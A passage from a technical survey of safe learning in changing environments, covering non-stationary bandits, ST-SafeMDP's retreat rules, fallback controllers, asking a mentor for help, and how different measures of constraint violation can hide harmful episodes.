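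These are worst cases, and some changing environments are easier. Rewards can vary a lot while the best option stays the same. In *Bandits in Flux*, Si Salem (2026) states a combined lower bound, based on earlier proofs, that also depends on how much the best option changes. When the best option rarely changes, the bound is again of order √T, however much the rewards vary. When rewards can only fall, and do so in a few abrupt steps, Seznec and colleagues achieve regret that grows logarithmically with time. But they also show that under a variation budget, the growth rate in Besbes and colleagues' lower bound applies even if rewards can only fall.

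### When can the error disappear?

The result for a growing budget concerns the worst pattern of change. In *Asymptotic Performance of Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization*, Bardou and Thiran (2025) instead study a typical world that never stops changing, drawn from a Gaussian process. They find that the error's long-run behaviour depends on whether each reading keeps bringing information the agent could not have predicted, rather than on the speed of change.

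If the changes consist of fixed rhythms, such as daily and weekly cycles, the agent can learn the strength of each rhythm once and then predict the future ever more accurately. Bardou and Thiran prove that the average regret of the optimistic algorithm GP-UCB then falls towards zero under mild conditions. If the changes have any irregular component, the expected regret of every algorithm stays above some positive constant. In one experiment, they compared a periodic world with an irregular one, where the correlation between consecutive values was 0.988 in both. The average regret fell towards zero in the periodic world and levelled off in the irregular one.

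The best possible prediction of a single option's next value, based on an unlimited record of noisy readings, has an error variance of

σ²(e^(2ρ) − 1),

where σ² is the variance of the noise and ρ is the new information per reading. With a noise standard deviation of 0.2 and ρ = 0.1, the standard deviation of the error is 0.094. A pessimist that subtracts two standard deviations could then seldom certify a setting with a margin much below 0.19, however long it had watched it. More frequent readings reduce the error but can't remove it.

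Unpredictability may add little regret in practice. Bardou and Thiran note that the constant in their theorem is typically tiny, so the theorem does not rule out staying close to the best setting. They also tested an imaginary agent that receives a noisy reading of every setting at every step. Its regret also levelled off in irregular worlds, as the theorem predicts. But GP-UCB, which receives a reading only of the setting it chooses, levelled off at up to 200 times that regret when the world changed slowly. Some of the difference may be due to how GP-UCB chooses settings, but the size of the gap suggests that limited observation can add far more regret than unpredictability. GP-UCB also has no safety limits, so its success in rhythmic worlds doesn't carry over to an agent whose limits keep it from collecting the necessary readings.

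### Evidence without the risky action

The two-worlds argument fails if the agent can safely observe something that differs between the worlds, such as the new guide rail through an inspection camera. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes work by Yu and Mannor on agents that can see some of the outcomes of options they didn't pick. These agents' regret grows roughly with the number of changes times the logarithm of time. Leaving out constants, two changes in 10,000 rounds give a regret of about 18, compared with a lower bound of 100 for agents that see only the outcomes of their own choices. This requires a sensor that responds to whatever makes the action dangerous, and a camera that shows the rail is new can't show whether it will hold at high speed.

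A simulator lets the agent try the fast speed without risking the machine, but engineers have to keep it up to date. If they built it from last year's measurements and correct it only with readings from the slow speed, its predictions for the fast speed will be the same whether or not the mechanic replaced the rail. The simulator will show the effect of the repair only if they add the new rail and correctly model how a rail affects jamming.

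Similar actions can also provide evidence, as they do in SafeOpt. Suppose that the margin changes by at most 0.1 per notch of a dial, and that every change in the world shifts the margin by at least 0.6 at some setting. A method from Gerogiannis and colleagues then puts a test point within 1.5 notches of every setting. The margin may slope in opposite directions before and after the change, so the shift at the nearest test point may be smaller than 0.6, but it is at least 0.6 − 2 × 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.3. A dial with 30 notches needs only ten test points, but three such dials need 1,000. The guarantee also requires the limit of 0.1 per notch to hold after the change. For example, if a cracked part fails abruptly above a certain speed, readings just below that speed may look normal. Some of the test points may also be unsafe.

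Besson and colleagues discuss a special case in which every option changes at the same time. The agent can then detect the change at the setting it already uses, without forced exploration. This solves only part of a pessimist's problem, because an alarm means that the old reasons for avoiding the fast speed may no longer apply, but doesn't show that the fast speed is now safe.

Variety in the situations an agent meets can sometimes replace exploration. Slivkins and colleagues report that an agent that never experiments can succeed if its situations are diverse enough and rewards depend on them linearly. If the agent knows only that similar options have similar rewards, it fails in almost all cases. A varied workload is therefore useful evidence only if the agent has a good model that connects one situation to another.

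Finally, an agent can learn from the records of others who did take the risky action. Banihashem and colleagues show that a small share of optimists can greatly reduce the regret of the whole group, because everyone sees their results. In a changing world, the records must also be recent and come from similar enough machines. A shared database doesn't help if every contributor is a pessimist who avoids the same actions. And if the fast speed still jams the machine, one of the optimists has to jam its own machine for the group to find out.

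## Where can the agent retreat when its certificates fail?

When its certificates lapse, a pessimistic learner usually goes back to a state it has already certified, but in a changing world that state may have become unsafe by the time the learner arrives.

### The way back

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) gives a rule for exploring safely in an environment that doesn't change. The agent moves between states, as a rover moves between squares on a map. A safe state can still be a trap if every move from it leads somewhere dangerous, so the agent enters a new state only if it can get there safely and return, through safe states, to one it had already certified. The return path can be any length because safe states stay safe.

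Recent methods still rely on this rule. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends it to agents whose moves don't always take them where they intended, and *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) combines it with a safe set that never shrinks. But if the world changes, the return path may close, or the states it leads to may no longer be safe.

Wachi and colleagues changed the destination. Their algorithm, ST-SafeMDP, treats the safety margin as a function of both time and state, and models it with a Gaussian process. At step t − 1, it decides which states the agent may enter at step t:

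1. It takes the lower bound on the margin of each state in the last safe set and subtracts allowances for distance and for one step of drift. A state is a candidate if the result is still at or above the safety limit.
2. It keeps only candidates that the agent can reach in one move from the last safe set.
3. Of these, it keeps only states from which the agent can be in a safe state at step t + 1, by moving once or staying put.

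The third condition is circular because the safe set for step t + 1 depends on the safe set for step t + 2, as well as on a reading the agent has not taken yet. ST-SafeMDP therefore replaces the safe set for step t + 1 with a conservative approximation, the set of states whose current lower bound would still meet the safety threshold after two steps of worst-case drift.

Like SafeOpt, ST-SafeMDP keeps the overlap of successive confidence intervals. This is sound because each interval describes a state's margin at one specific time, and that margin doesn't change later.

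### A shrinking corridor

Suppose a corridor has four states in a row. The agent can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring state. It knows all the margins at step 0 and knows that they can fall by at most 0.2 per step. They actually fall by the full 0.2 at every step.

| State | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
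| C | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| D | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.5 |

The agent starts in B. The fixed-world rule allows it to move to C, because C will be safe at step 1 and is next to B, which the agent has already certified. At step 2, B, C and D are all unsafe and A is two moves away, so an agent in C is trapped. ST-SafeMDP rules out the move to C because only A can stay safe through two steps of drift, and the agent can reach A in time only if it is in A or B at step 1.

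At step 1 the agent has to plan again. State A will still be safe at step 2, but nothing will be safe at step 3, so no state meets all the conditions and the safe set is empty. The algorithm has no rule for this case. Wachi and colleagues prove that if the agent picks its next state from the safe set, that state is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, but they don't prove that the set will always contain a state.

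Looking one step further ahead may also not be enough. Suppose A starts with a margin of 2.0, B and C with 0.5 and D with 0.7, and the agent is in C. ST-SafeMDP allows it to enter D at step 1. But B and C become unsafe at step 3, which cuts D off from A, and D becomes unsafe at step 4. Once the agent has entered D, it can no longer reach A in time, but the algorithm does not detect the problem until step 2.

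ST-SafeMDP tries to reduce such dangers by choosing carefully where to take its next reading. Its objective is

max over the next state of [ min over all later readings of (|S(t)| + |S(t+1)| + … + |S(N)|) ],

where |S(i)| is the number of states in the safe set at step i and N is the last step. The agent looks for the reading that will keep the most states certified over the rest of the mission, even if every later reading is as unfavourable as possible. Wachi and colleagues show that this total is at least the size of the present safe set plus, for each later step, the number of present states whose certificates would last that long.

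Maximising this objective directly is hard, so the agent uses a shortcut. Among neighbouring safe states, it prefers those that might expand the safe set, and picks the one with the highest predicted margin plus three times the width of its confidence interval. SafeOpt uses only the width. Adding the predicted margin favours states likely to stay safe for longer. But the objective counts certified states anywhere on the map, including those the agent can't reach from where it stands, so the agent can still fall into the trap in D.

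### Random maps and the lunar south pole

Wachi and colleagues first tested the algorithm on 100 random maps of 20 by 20 squares whose safety values drifted gradually. They then simulated a solar-powered rover near the lunar south pole, in an area of about one square kilometre on de Gerlache Rim. A square was safe if it was bright enough. The mission lasted about 15 days, divided into 200 steps. The table also gives the share of truly safe states that each method certified.

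| Method | Random maps: failures | Safe states certified | Moon: unsafe actions | Safe states certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-SafeMDP | 0 | 43% | 0 | 24% |
| Assumes that all states change equally | 25 | 36% | 14 | 22% |
| Assumes a fixed world | 36 | 28% | 17 | 21% |
| Seeks information without safety limits | 100 | – | 55 | – |
| Moves at random | 100 | – | 47 | – |

ST-SafeMDP did not certify any unsafe states in either test. When the agent assumed that the world was fixed, 22 per cent of the states it certified were unsafe on the random maps and 28 per cent on the Moon. It also found fewer of the safe states than ST-SafeMDP did.

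The safety theorem doesn't explain this record. It requires very wide confidence intervals, calculated with the same constant of 300 as SafeOpt's, but the intervals in the simulations extended only 1.4 standard deviations either side of the prediction. The lunar test was also easier than real lunar conditions. Wachi and colleagues had only five images of the area, so they filled in the time between them by blending each image gradually into the next. A real shadow's edge can cross a square quickly, but in the simulation the square darkens over dozens of steps, which gives the agent time to leave.

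They also exclude hazards that appear suddenly between steps, and hazards that are either present or absent, such as cliffs and rocks. ST-SafeMDP therefore helps the agent retreat only from drift. If a part cracks overnight, the agent needs somewhere to go whose safety doesn't depend on its recent certificates.

### The fallback is a certificate too

When its certificates fail, the agent can retreat to a fallback. But this assumes the fallback is safe whatever has changed, which is a much stronger assumption than any certificate discussed so far makes, and it too needs evidence.

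The best evidence that a retreat is safe is a physical reason that doesn't depend on what the agent has learned. For example, a press with its power off can't crush anything. But stopping isn't always possible or harmless. A drone can't stop in mid-air, and the robotaxis that froze during the San Francisco blackout blocked traffic. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) assumes that an agent can't end its task early, so it has to stay safe indefinitely.

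Engineers can also design a controller to withstand a stated range of conditions, such as any load up to 10 kilograms. This certificate holds only while conditions stay within that range. A third kind of evidence is a record of tests. If a fallback passes 300 independent tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but only under the conditions of those tests. The agent seldom uses its fallback, so the record may be years old when the fallback is needed. Testing it regularly while everything is working would keep the record current but sacrifice some performance.

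Holzapfel and colleagues used the controller settings supplied with their drone's firmware as the fallback. After an alarm, their method lets the agent try controllers whose cost is up to about 23 per cent above the fallback's latest result. This safety limit is about 12.3 if the fallback's cost is 10, but rises to about 24.6 if a change raises that cost to 20. The limit would then no longer protect a drone that crashes at a cost of 22. Holzapfel and colleagues assume this case doesn't occur, but an engineer could also add a limit that doesn't change with the fallback's cost.

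A poor fallback can do more harm than none. *SafeExplorer* (2026) uses a separate recovery controller to catch simulated walking robots before they fall. When that controller was too weak, a two-legged robot failed to learn its task and fell about three times as often as one trained by a standard algorithm without any recovery.

Agents can also learn a fallback. *RECREG* (2026) trains a backup policy alongside the policy for the main task, and lets the main policy act only where the backup could keep the agent safe. Early in training, the agent may still take unsafe actions because the backup isn't good yet. A large change in the environment could cause the same problem again, since a backup learned under the old conditions may go out of date together with the certificates it is meant to replace.

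*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the time dependence explicit by using a fallback controller for each time step. It permits an action only if the next step's controller can handle every state the action might lead to. ST-SafeMDP's third condition follows the same logic. Again, it is difficult to know in advance what the next controller will be able to handle.

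### What to keep after an alarm

Once the agent is safe in its fallback, it has to decide what to do with its old data. Event-Triggered SafeOpt discards nearly all of it after an alarm. No old reading can then support a false certificate, but the agent has to restart its exploration from the beginning, even if the change affected only a few controllers. In the drone simulations, exploration took 15 of 60 rounds.

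Discounting old data avoids this loss and doesn't need an alarm, but it reacts more slowly to a sudden change. In the earlier example of the cracked machine, if each reading loses 5 per cent of its weight per step, the lower bound takes about 26 harmful trials to fall below zero. CUSUM raised its alarm after three, so an agent that discards its data at that point is much safer. Discounting is better suited to slow drift, where last week's readings are still roughly right and there is no clear moment to discard them.

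*This Too Shall Pass* (2024) drops an old observation if removing it makes little difference to the model's predictions for all future times. This keeps useful old readings for longer than a fixed window would. However, the test relies on the model's own assumptions about how fast the world changes. If the kernel implies slow drift, a reading from before the crack will still seem relevant.

If earlier conditions are likely to return, the agent can store what it learned about them. *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection* (2021) uses its change detector to decide whether to learn a new policy or reuse an old one. Context Q-learning, from *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2019), keeps a separate set of learned values for each condition and switches when it detects a change. It relies on a known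 order of conditions, so if they occur in a different order, it updates the wrong values.

*SafeAdapt* (2026) stores a certificate instead of data. It marks out a region of policy parameters where every policy is safe for an earlier task, and the agent can adapt to a new task within that region. One test environment is a frozen lake with holes in the ice. The certificate still applies if the agent returns to the old lake, but it doesn't show where the holes are in a new one. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) found that, with existing methods, preserving old knowledge can also conflict with staying safe now.

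To reuse a stored certificate, the agent must recognise that the conditions it covers have returned. Suppose the agent's fallback has a margin of 0.5 in summer and 0.4 in winter, and the noise in each reading of the margin has a standard deviation of 0.2. The agent needs about 37 readings before the evidence favours the right season by 100 to 1. If the margins differed by 0.6, one or two readings would be enough. Even strong evidence for winter over summer doesn't rule out a third condition that the agent has never met, in which the fallback behaves as it does in winter but other actions have become dangerous.

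### Asking a mentor

An agent can also retreat by asking a mentor for help. A mentor is a trusted person or policy that chooses an action in the agent's place, such as a surgeon who supervises a surgical robot. An agent that always has to ask hasn't learned to act on its own, so the aim is to ask less often over time without becoming less safe.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies when this is possible. In each round, the agent sees an input, such as a patient's scan, and either acts or asks the mentor. The payoff of an action is the probability that it avoids catastrophe in that round. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is therefore the product of its payoffs, and its regret is the mentor's overall chance minus its own.

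A small risk in every round lowers the product of the survival chances much more than their average. An agent with a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving each round has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. Plaut and colleagues therefore require total regret, not just average regret per round, to approach zero as the number of rounds T grows. The share of rounds in which the agent asks for help must also approach zero. The agent never observes its payoffs, because in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

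The agent can still learn from the mentor's answers if similar inputs call for similar actions. This assumption, called local generalisation, is that using the mentor's answer for input x′ on another input x changes the payoff by at most L times the distance between the two inputs.

This alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent whose share of questions approaches zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Suppose there are two actions and the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 20,000 sections. In each section, one action is safe and the other slightly risky, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help identify it in the others. Let L be 1. A wrong choice then carries an average 0.0000125 chance of catastrophe. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds has to guess in at least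 95 per cent of the sections, and will be wrong in about half of those. Over the million rounds, these small risks reduce its chance of survival to about 0.3 per cent.

The agent can do better if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn. One sufficient condition is that the class has finite VC dimension and the inputs aren't too concentrated in any one place. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the policies in the class can produce every possible combination of answers. For example, if the mentor always chooses the slow speed above some unknown load, the agent can roughly locate that load with a few well-placed questions.

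The algorithm combines two methods. To limit the number of mistakes, it gives every candidate policy a weight, asks the mentor at random intervals, and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answers. It also asks whenever the mentor has not already given the agent's planned answer for a similar enough input, which limits how much harm each mistake can do. If the agent makes 1,000 mistakes that each carry a risk of at most 0.00001, their combined risk is at most 1 per cent.

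The agent's questions become rare only slowly. With inputs described by n numbers, the bound on questions over T rounds grows as T to the power (4n + 1)/(4n + 2). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is 10 per cent of a million rounds for n = 1 and 72 per cent for n = 10. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces these figures to about 3 and 53 per cent, and extends the result to agents whose actions have lasting consequences and who must earn rewards as well as survive. But both versions need a reliable way to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, which remains a major open problem.

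### When the mentor's advice goes out of date

Both papers assume that the mentor's policy never changes. Plaut, Zhu and Russell let the payoffs vary over time, but note that the fixed policy and local generalisation together limit this variation. The theorem therefore doesn't cover worlds where the right answer changes.

Suppose the mentor approved the fast speed for thin material in January, but by June a guide rail has worn out and she would choose the slow speed. The agent sees the same material, finds it familiar and doesn't ask. Its familiarity test compares inputs but ignores the age of the answer, so it treats the mentor's advice as a certificate that never expires. The random questions will eventually bring in her new answer, but the weights depend on all past answers, so the old policy keeps its lead until the new disagreements outnumber the old ones.

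An expiry date would solve this, but the agent would have to keep asking questions. If its experience covers 50 kinds of situation and each answer lasts 1,000 steps, it would need to ask about 50 questions every 1,000 steps. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (2015) studies a similar problem in classification. Its algorithm works in batches, asking for labels and discarding candidate rules that make too many mistakes on recent labels. This may not work for an agent facing catastrophe, because the algorithm relies on counting mistakes and the agent may not survive its first one.

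The problem is worse if the mentor herself doesn't know about the worn rail. The agent can ask at every step, copy her perfectly and have no regret, even though both jam the machine. Plaut, Zhu and Russell acknowledge that their guarantee means little with an unsafe mentor, and suggest that applications without a safe mentor may be better avoided.

People's reliability can change within hours. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases correctly cleared fell from 82.7 per cent in the early morning to 71.7 per cent in the late morning. The paper's system uses an expert's recent record to assign the next case to the expert or the model. In tests with simulated experts, it was more accurate than systems that ignore time.

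But the system gets evidence about the expert's accuracy only from the cases it sends her. Between those cases, it keeps the last result. If she makes a few mistakes before lunch and the system stops consulting her, it gets no evidence that she has recovered afterwards. A pessimistic learner has the same problem with actions it has ruled out.

Having several mentors helps only if the agent can judge between them. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) allow experts to come and go and their accuracy to drift. Their algorithm sometimes picks an expert or an answer at random to keep its estimates current, which is too dangerous if one wrong answer can be fatal. They also point out that experts can be compared only against a consistent source of truth. When the guide rail wears out, that source has to be an inspection of the machine, because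 mentors who all learned on the old rail may agree and still be wrong.

Finally, these models assume that the mentor answers at once, no matter how many agents ask. A change that makes one agent's situation unfamiliar is likely to do the same to every agent of its kind, as the San Francisco blackout did to Waymo's cars. So an agent that relies on a mentor also needs a fallback that is safe for as long as the answer may take.

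## Can an agent re-explore fast enough to keep up and stay safe?

A fallback or a mentor can keep an agent safe while its certificates are out of date, but the agent needs new certificates before it can do much useful work. It gets them by re-exploration, which means retesting options whose certificates have lapsed or may be stale. Each test takes time, and the other certificates age in the meantime.

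### An illustration: how many settings can one agent keep certified?

Suppose a machine has many settings, and testing one gives no information about the others. Each setting has a safety margin of 0.5 that can change by at most 0.02 per step, and the noise in each reading has a standard deviation of 0.2. The agent runs one test per step and uses only new readings to renew a certificate.

If a renewal takes n tests, two standard errors are 0.4/√n. Leaving out the small drift during the renewal itself, the new certificate lasts

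(0.5 − 0.4/√n)/0.02 steps.

The agent has to retest each setting before its certificate lapses, because a pessimistic learner is not allowed to test it afterwards. In the meantime, it can renew other settings, which takes n steps each. The number of settings it can keep certified is therefore the certificate's lifetime divided by n.

| Tests per renewal | Lower bound on the margin | Steps the certificate lasts | Settings kept certified | The same with drift of 0.04 |
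|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 15 | 3 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.37 | 18 | 2 | 1 |
| 16 | 0.40 | 20 | 1 | 0 |

More tests per renewal make each certificate last longer, but the agent can then keep fewer settings certified. It can keep at most about five certified, or two if the drift doubles. For a margin m, noise σ and drift δ, this maximum is roughly m³/(27σ²δ). Halving the noise quadruples it, while halving the margins divides it by eight.

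Even five settings is optimistic, because the calculation assumes that the readings average exactly 0.5. The average will be lower about half the time, and the certificate may then lapse before the agent returns. If each renewal has to last long enough about 98 per cent of the time, the agent can keep only one setting certified, with six tests per renewal. It can keep more settings certified by reusing old readings and allowing for their age. If it tests the settings in rotation and averages the last two readings of each, it can keep seven certified instead of five, again assuming that the readings average 0.5.

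Similarity between settings can help much more. Suppose the settings are notches on a dial and the margin changes by at most 0.02 per notch. The agent picks two test points and renews each with three tests, so it returns to each every six steps. The lower bound at a test point is 0.27 after a renewal and 0.15 just before the next one. A bound of 0.15 is enough to certify every setting up to seven notches away, so the two test points cover 30 settings.

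How many settings the agent can keep certified depends heavily on how similar neighbouring settings are. If the margin can change by 0.1 per notch, the agent can keep only six certified. Extra dials also make the task harder. Three dials with 30 notches each have 27,000 combinations, and if distance is the total number of notches moved across all three dials, the two test points cover 1,150 of them, or about 4 per cent.

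*Interference Constrained Beam Alignment for Time-Varying Channels via Kernelized Bandits* (Deng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) uses similarity between beams to steer a radio signal. The transmitter has to give one moving user a strong signal without causing too much interference for others. A Gaussian process shares each reading among similar beams, and the agent restarts at fixed intervals, discarding all its data. In a simulation with 100 beams, radio conditions changed suddenly at steps 100 and 300. The method coped with both changes, while the average regret of a version without restarts rose sharply. Similarity helped the agent relearn, but interference still exceeded its limit after the first change, and the agent needed some time to bring the average back down.

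### Restarting under a variation budget

In many tasks, an action also affects the situation in which the agent acts next. Ding and Lavaei (2023) modeled such tasks as constrained Markov decision processes in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*. The agent goes through M episodes of H steps each. In each episode, it should earn as much reward as possible while its expected safety score meets that episode's requirement. Rewards, safety scores and the probabilities of moving between states can change between episodes, but the total change must stay within a variation budget B, which also counts changes in the best policy. The agent knows B in advance.

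Their algorithm works as follows:

1. The agent estimates the reward and safety score that each action leads to, using only data since the last restart. It adds a bonus to uncertain estimates, so it is optimistic about both.
2. It keeps a price for safety. The price rises when the estimated score falls short of the requirement and falls when the score exceeds it.
3. It makes an action more likely if its estimated reward, plus the price multiplied by its estimated score, is high.
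4. At fixed intervals it discards its old data. It also periodically resets its policy, so that every action becomes equally likely again.

A longer restart interval increases the loss from stale data but reduces the loss from relearning after restarts. If the agent keeps data for W episodes, the first loss is about B·W in total and the second is about M/√W, ignoring constants. They are equal when W = (M/B)^(2/3), which matches the batch length in the lower bound for bandits without safety limits. The total loss also grows at the same rate as that bound.

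The agent must also know something about the constraints, and Ding and Lavaei give two alternatives. In the first, it knows a number γ such that in every episode some policy exceeds the required score by at least γ, but it needn't know which policy. Switching to that policy would lower the reward by at most H, so if the penalty per unit of shortfall is above H/γ, falling short is never worthwhile. The agent can therefore cap this penalty, which limits the damage from errors in the estimated scores.

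The second alternative does not require such slack, but the agent must know how much the constraints can change between restarts. Ding and Lavaei suggest this for energy systems, where operators often have demand forecasts. The agent adds an allowance for this change to its estimated scores and uses an extra term to keep the weight it puts on the constraints from growing out of control.

With a known γ and a limited number of states and actions, both regret and constraint violation grow at most as B^(1/3)·M^(2/3). With known local budgets, both grow as M^(3/4), or the agent can reduce regret growth to M^(2/3) by letting violation grow as M^(5/6). As with bandits, the guarantee is no longer useful if the total change grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

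These rates leave out large constants. For a small problem with 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps per episode, γ = 1 and B = 1, the known factors in the first bound multiply M^(2/3) by about 2,500. The agent can't lose more than 10 per episode, so the bound becomes informative only after about 16 million episodes. The actual loss may be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't show that an agent can keep up on a realistic timescale.

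### When nobody knows the budget

*Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (Wei, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) removes the need to know B. It starts with an algorithm that is given B and also restarts at fixed intervals. This agent aims slightly above the required safety score so that later surpluses can make up for early shortfalls.

When the budget B is unknown, they divide the run into shorter periods. At the start of each period, an outer algorithm picks a guess for B from a list, and the inner algorithm uses that guess until the period ends. The outer algorithm then scores the guess. If the agent met its total safety requirement, the guess gets credit for the reward. Otherwise it gets a small credit, which is larger when the safety score is closer to the requirement. Guesses that score higher are more likely to be picked in later periods.

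With a million episodes, each period lasts about 2,150 episodes. The agent finds out that a guess is bad by using it, so it may fail to meet its safety requirement for a whole period.

| Method | What the agent knows | Regret grows as | Netted violation grows as | Regret per episode after a million episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and Lavaei | B and γ | M^(2/3) | M^(2/3) | 0.01 |
| Ding and Lavaei | B and local budgets | M^(3/4) | M^(3/4) | 0.03 |
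| Wei and colleagues | B | M^(4/5) | zero for large M | 0.06 |
| Wei and colleagues | not B | M^(8/9) | zero for large M | 0.22 |

The last column assumes B = 1 and ignores constants. Not knowing the budget more than triples the regret in this comparison. But for problems with a suitable linear structure, Wei and colleagues describe a refinement that achieves M^(3/4) regret without knowing the budget.

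The "zero violation" result applies only to very long runs. The formula requires more than 10^40 episodes for a problem with two states, two actions, two steps per episode, a slack of 1 and a budget of 1. The method may need far fewer in practice, and in a simulated grid world it met its constraint while two older algorithms did not.

### How a harmful run can count as safe

Both papers measure net violation over the whole run, so safe episodes can offset harmful ones. Suppose an agent stays 0.1 inside its limit in 990 episodes and exceeds it by 9.9 in the other ten. The safe episodes contribute −99 and the harmful ones +99, so the net violation is zero, even if exceeding the limit by 5 is enough to wreck the machine.

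Netting makes sense when staying under the limit later can make up for exceeding it earlier. Ding and Lavaei mention supply chains and energy systems, where supply and demand need to balance only over time. They also point out that an agent can't be expected to meet an unknown, changing constraint in every episode. Netting makes no sense for collisions, because avoiding the next crash doesn't undo the last one.

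*Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (Aggarwal, 2026) compares three ways of counting constraint violations. The first takes only the final total, so steps inside the limit offset steps over it. The second takes the largest total over any unbroken run of steps. Within the run, a step inside the limit can offset an earlier excess, but steps before the run don't count. The third adds up every excess and gives no credit for steps inside the limit. Suppose an agent alternates between 1 inside its limit and 1 over it for 1,000 steps, while another is 1 inside for the first 500 steps and 1 over for the rest. Both score 0 on the first measure and 500 on the third, but on the second measure the alternating agent scores 1 and the other scores 500.

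| Order of steps | Final total | Worst run of steps | Every excess counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 0 | 1 | 500 |
| All safe steps first | 0 | 500 | 500 |

The second measure is the battery size needed to cover the excess, if safe steps recharge the battery only up to its capacity. The first agent needs a battery of size 1, while the second needs one of size 500. Aggarwal's algorithm keeps this measure to about √(T·log T) over T steps, even with noisy readings, as long as some fixed action is safe at every step.

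A mixture of actions can hide harm in a similar way. Si Salem proves that a bandit algorithm can keep its netted violation to about √T without knowing any variation budget. The proof requires that one fixed mixture of actions be strictly safe at every step, although the agent needn't know which. If an agent takes an action 0.2 inside the limit nine times out of ten and an action 0.8 over it the rest of the time, the mixture is 0.1 inside the limit on average. This mixture satisfies the condition even though one trial in ten is harmful.

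### Counting only the harm

*Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2024) measures positive violation, the sum of the amounts by which the agent's policy exceeds its limit in each episode, so safe episodes can't offset harmful ones. Its algorithm keeps both regret and positive violation to about √T + C over T episodes, with the agent observing only the results of its own actions. C is the total across episodes of how far the average rewards and costs are from one fixed set of reference values. The rewards and costs can change, but the probabilities of moving between states stay the same.

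C treats change very differently from a variation budget. Suppose the cost of one action changes during 10,000 episodes:

| Change in cost | Variation budget used | C |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by 0.6 halfway through and stays there | 0.6 | 3,000 |
| Rises steadily by 0.6 in total | 0.6 | 1,500 |
| Jumps by 0.6 for a single episode, 100 times | 120 | 60 |

A result based on C is therefore useful when disturbances are brief and the old conditions return, as with a faulty power supply, but it is of little use after a lasting change such as a cracked part. If the action was at its limit before the crack, an agent that never notices the change exceeds the limit by 0.6 in each of the last 5,000 episodes, for a total of 3,000. The bound of √T + C is about 3,100, so even this agent satisfies it.

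A pessimistic learner that assumes too much drift becomes more cautious and certifies less. The agent of Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues does the opposite, because it is optimistic about costs and permits any policy that could plausibly be safe. If it overestimates C, its confidence intervals widen and it permits more policies, which weakens the bound on violation. An underestimate leaves that bound intact but may rule out the best policy. If C is unknown, a higher-level procedure tries guesses of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and learns which one works best, though it still needs a lower limit on how much slack the best of the safe policies has.

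*Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues, 2026) gives a version for bandits, where actions don't affect later situations. Here C counts only changes in the constraints, so rewards can change freely without weakening the result. If the agent sees the rewards and constraint values of all actions after each round, both regret and positive violation are about √T + C. If it sees only the results of its own action, the violation bound stays the same but the regret bound rises to √T + C√T. With 10,000 rounds and C = 60, the regret bound rises from about 160 to about 6,100.

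Even this result requires the agent to spend about √T rounds at the start trying all actions equally often, including any dangerous ones. The paper also measures the violation of the agent's mixture of actions rather than of the action it actually takes. It has to, because the best permitted mixture may itself include harmful actions, in which case the total violation from the actions taken would grow in proportion to time even if the agent played that mixture from the first round.

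These agents limit the total harm, but they learn partly by exceeding the limits, so none of them is a pessimistic learner. A total positive violation of √T after a million steps could mean 1,000 steps that each exceed the limit by 1. If any one of these steps would wreck the machine, the agent needs a guarantee for every step. *Real-Time Hard Peak Age-of-Information Safety with No-Regret Learning* (2026) points out, for network deadlines, that an algorithm can miss a deadline even if its total violation always stays below a constant.

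### No violation at any step

An agent can avoid every violation if it sees enough and the constraints change slowly enough. *Safety in the Face of Adversity* gives a simple rule for this. Let gₜ(x) be the constraint value of action x in round t, where zero or less is safe, and suppose that no constraint value can change by more than δ between rounds. After each round, the agent sees the whole function, including the values for actions it didn't take. It then chooses the best action, judged by the last round's losses, among those that satisfied the last constraint with at least δ to spare. The proof of safety takes one line:

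gₜ(x) ≤ gₜ₋₁(x) + δ ≤ 0.

For a machine with δ = 0.02, any setting whose margin was at least 0.02 in the last round is still safe in this one. The agent never has to run its own tests to renew a certificate, because it gets a complete, exact new set of certificates after every round.

The agent has to know:

- the drift bound δ, which must hold for every action;
- one safe action for the first round.

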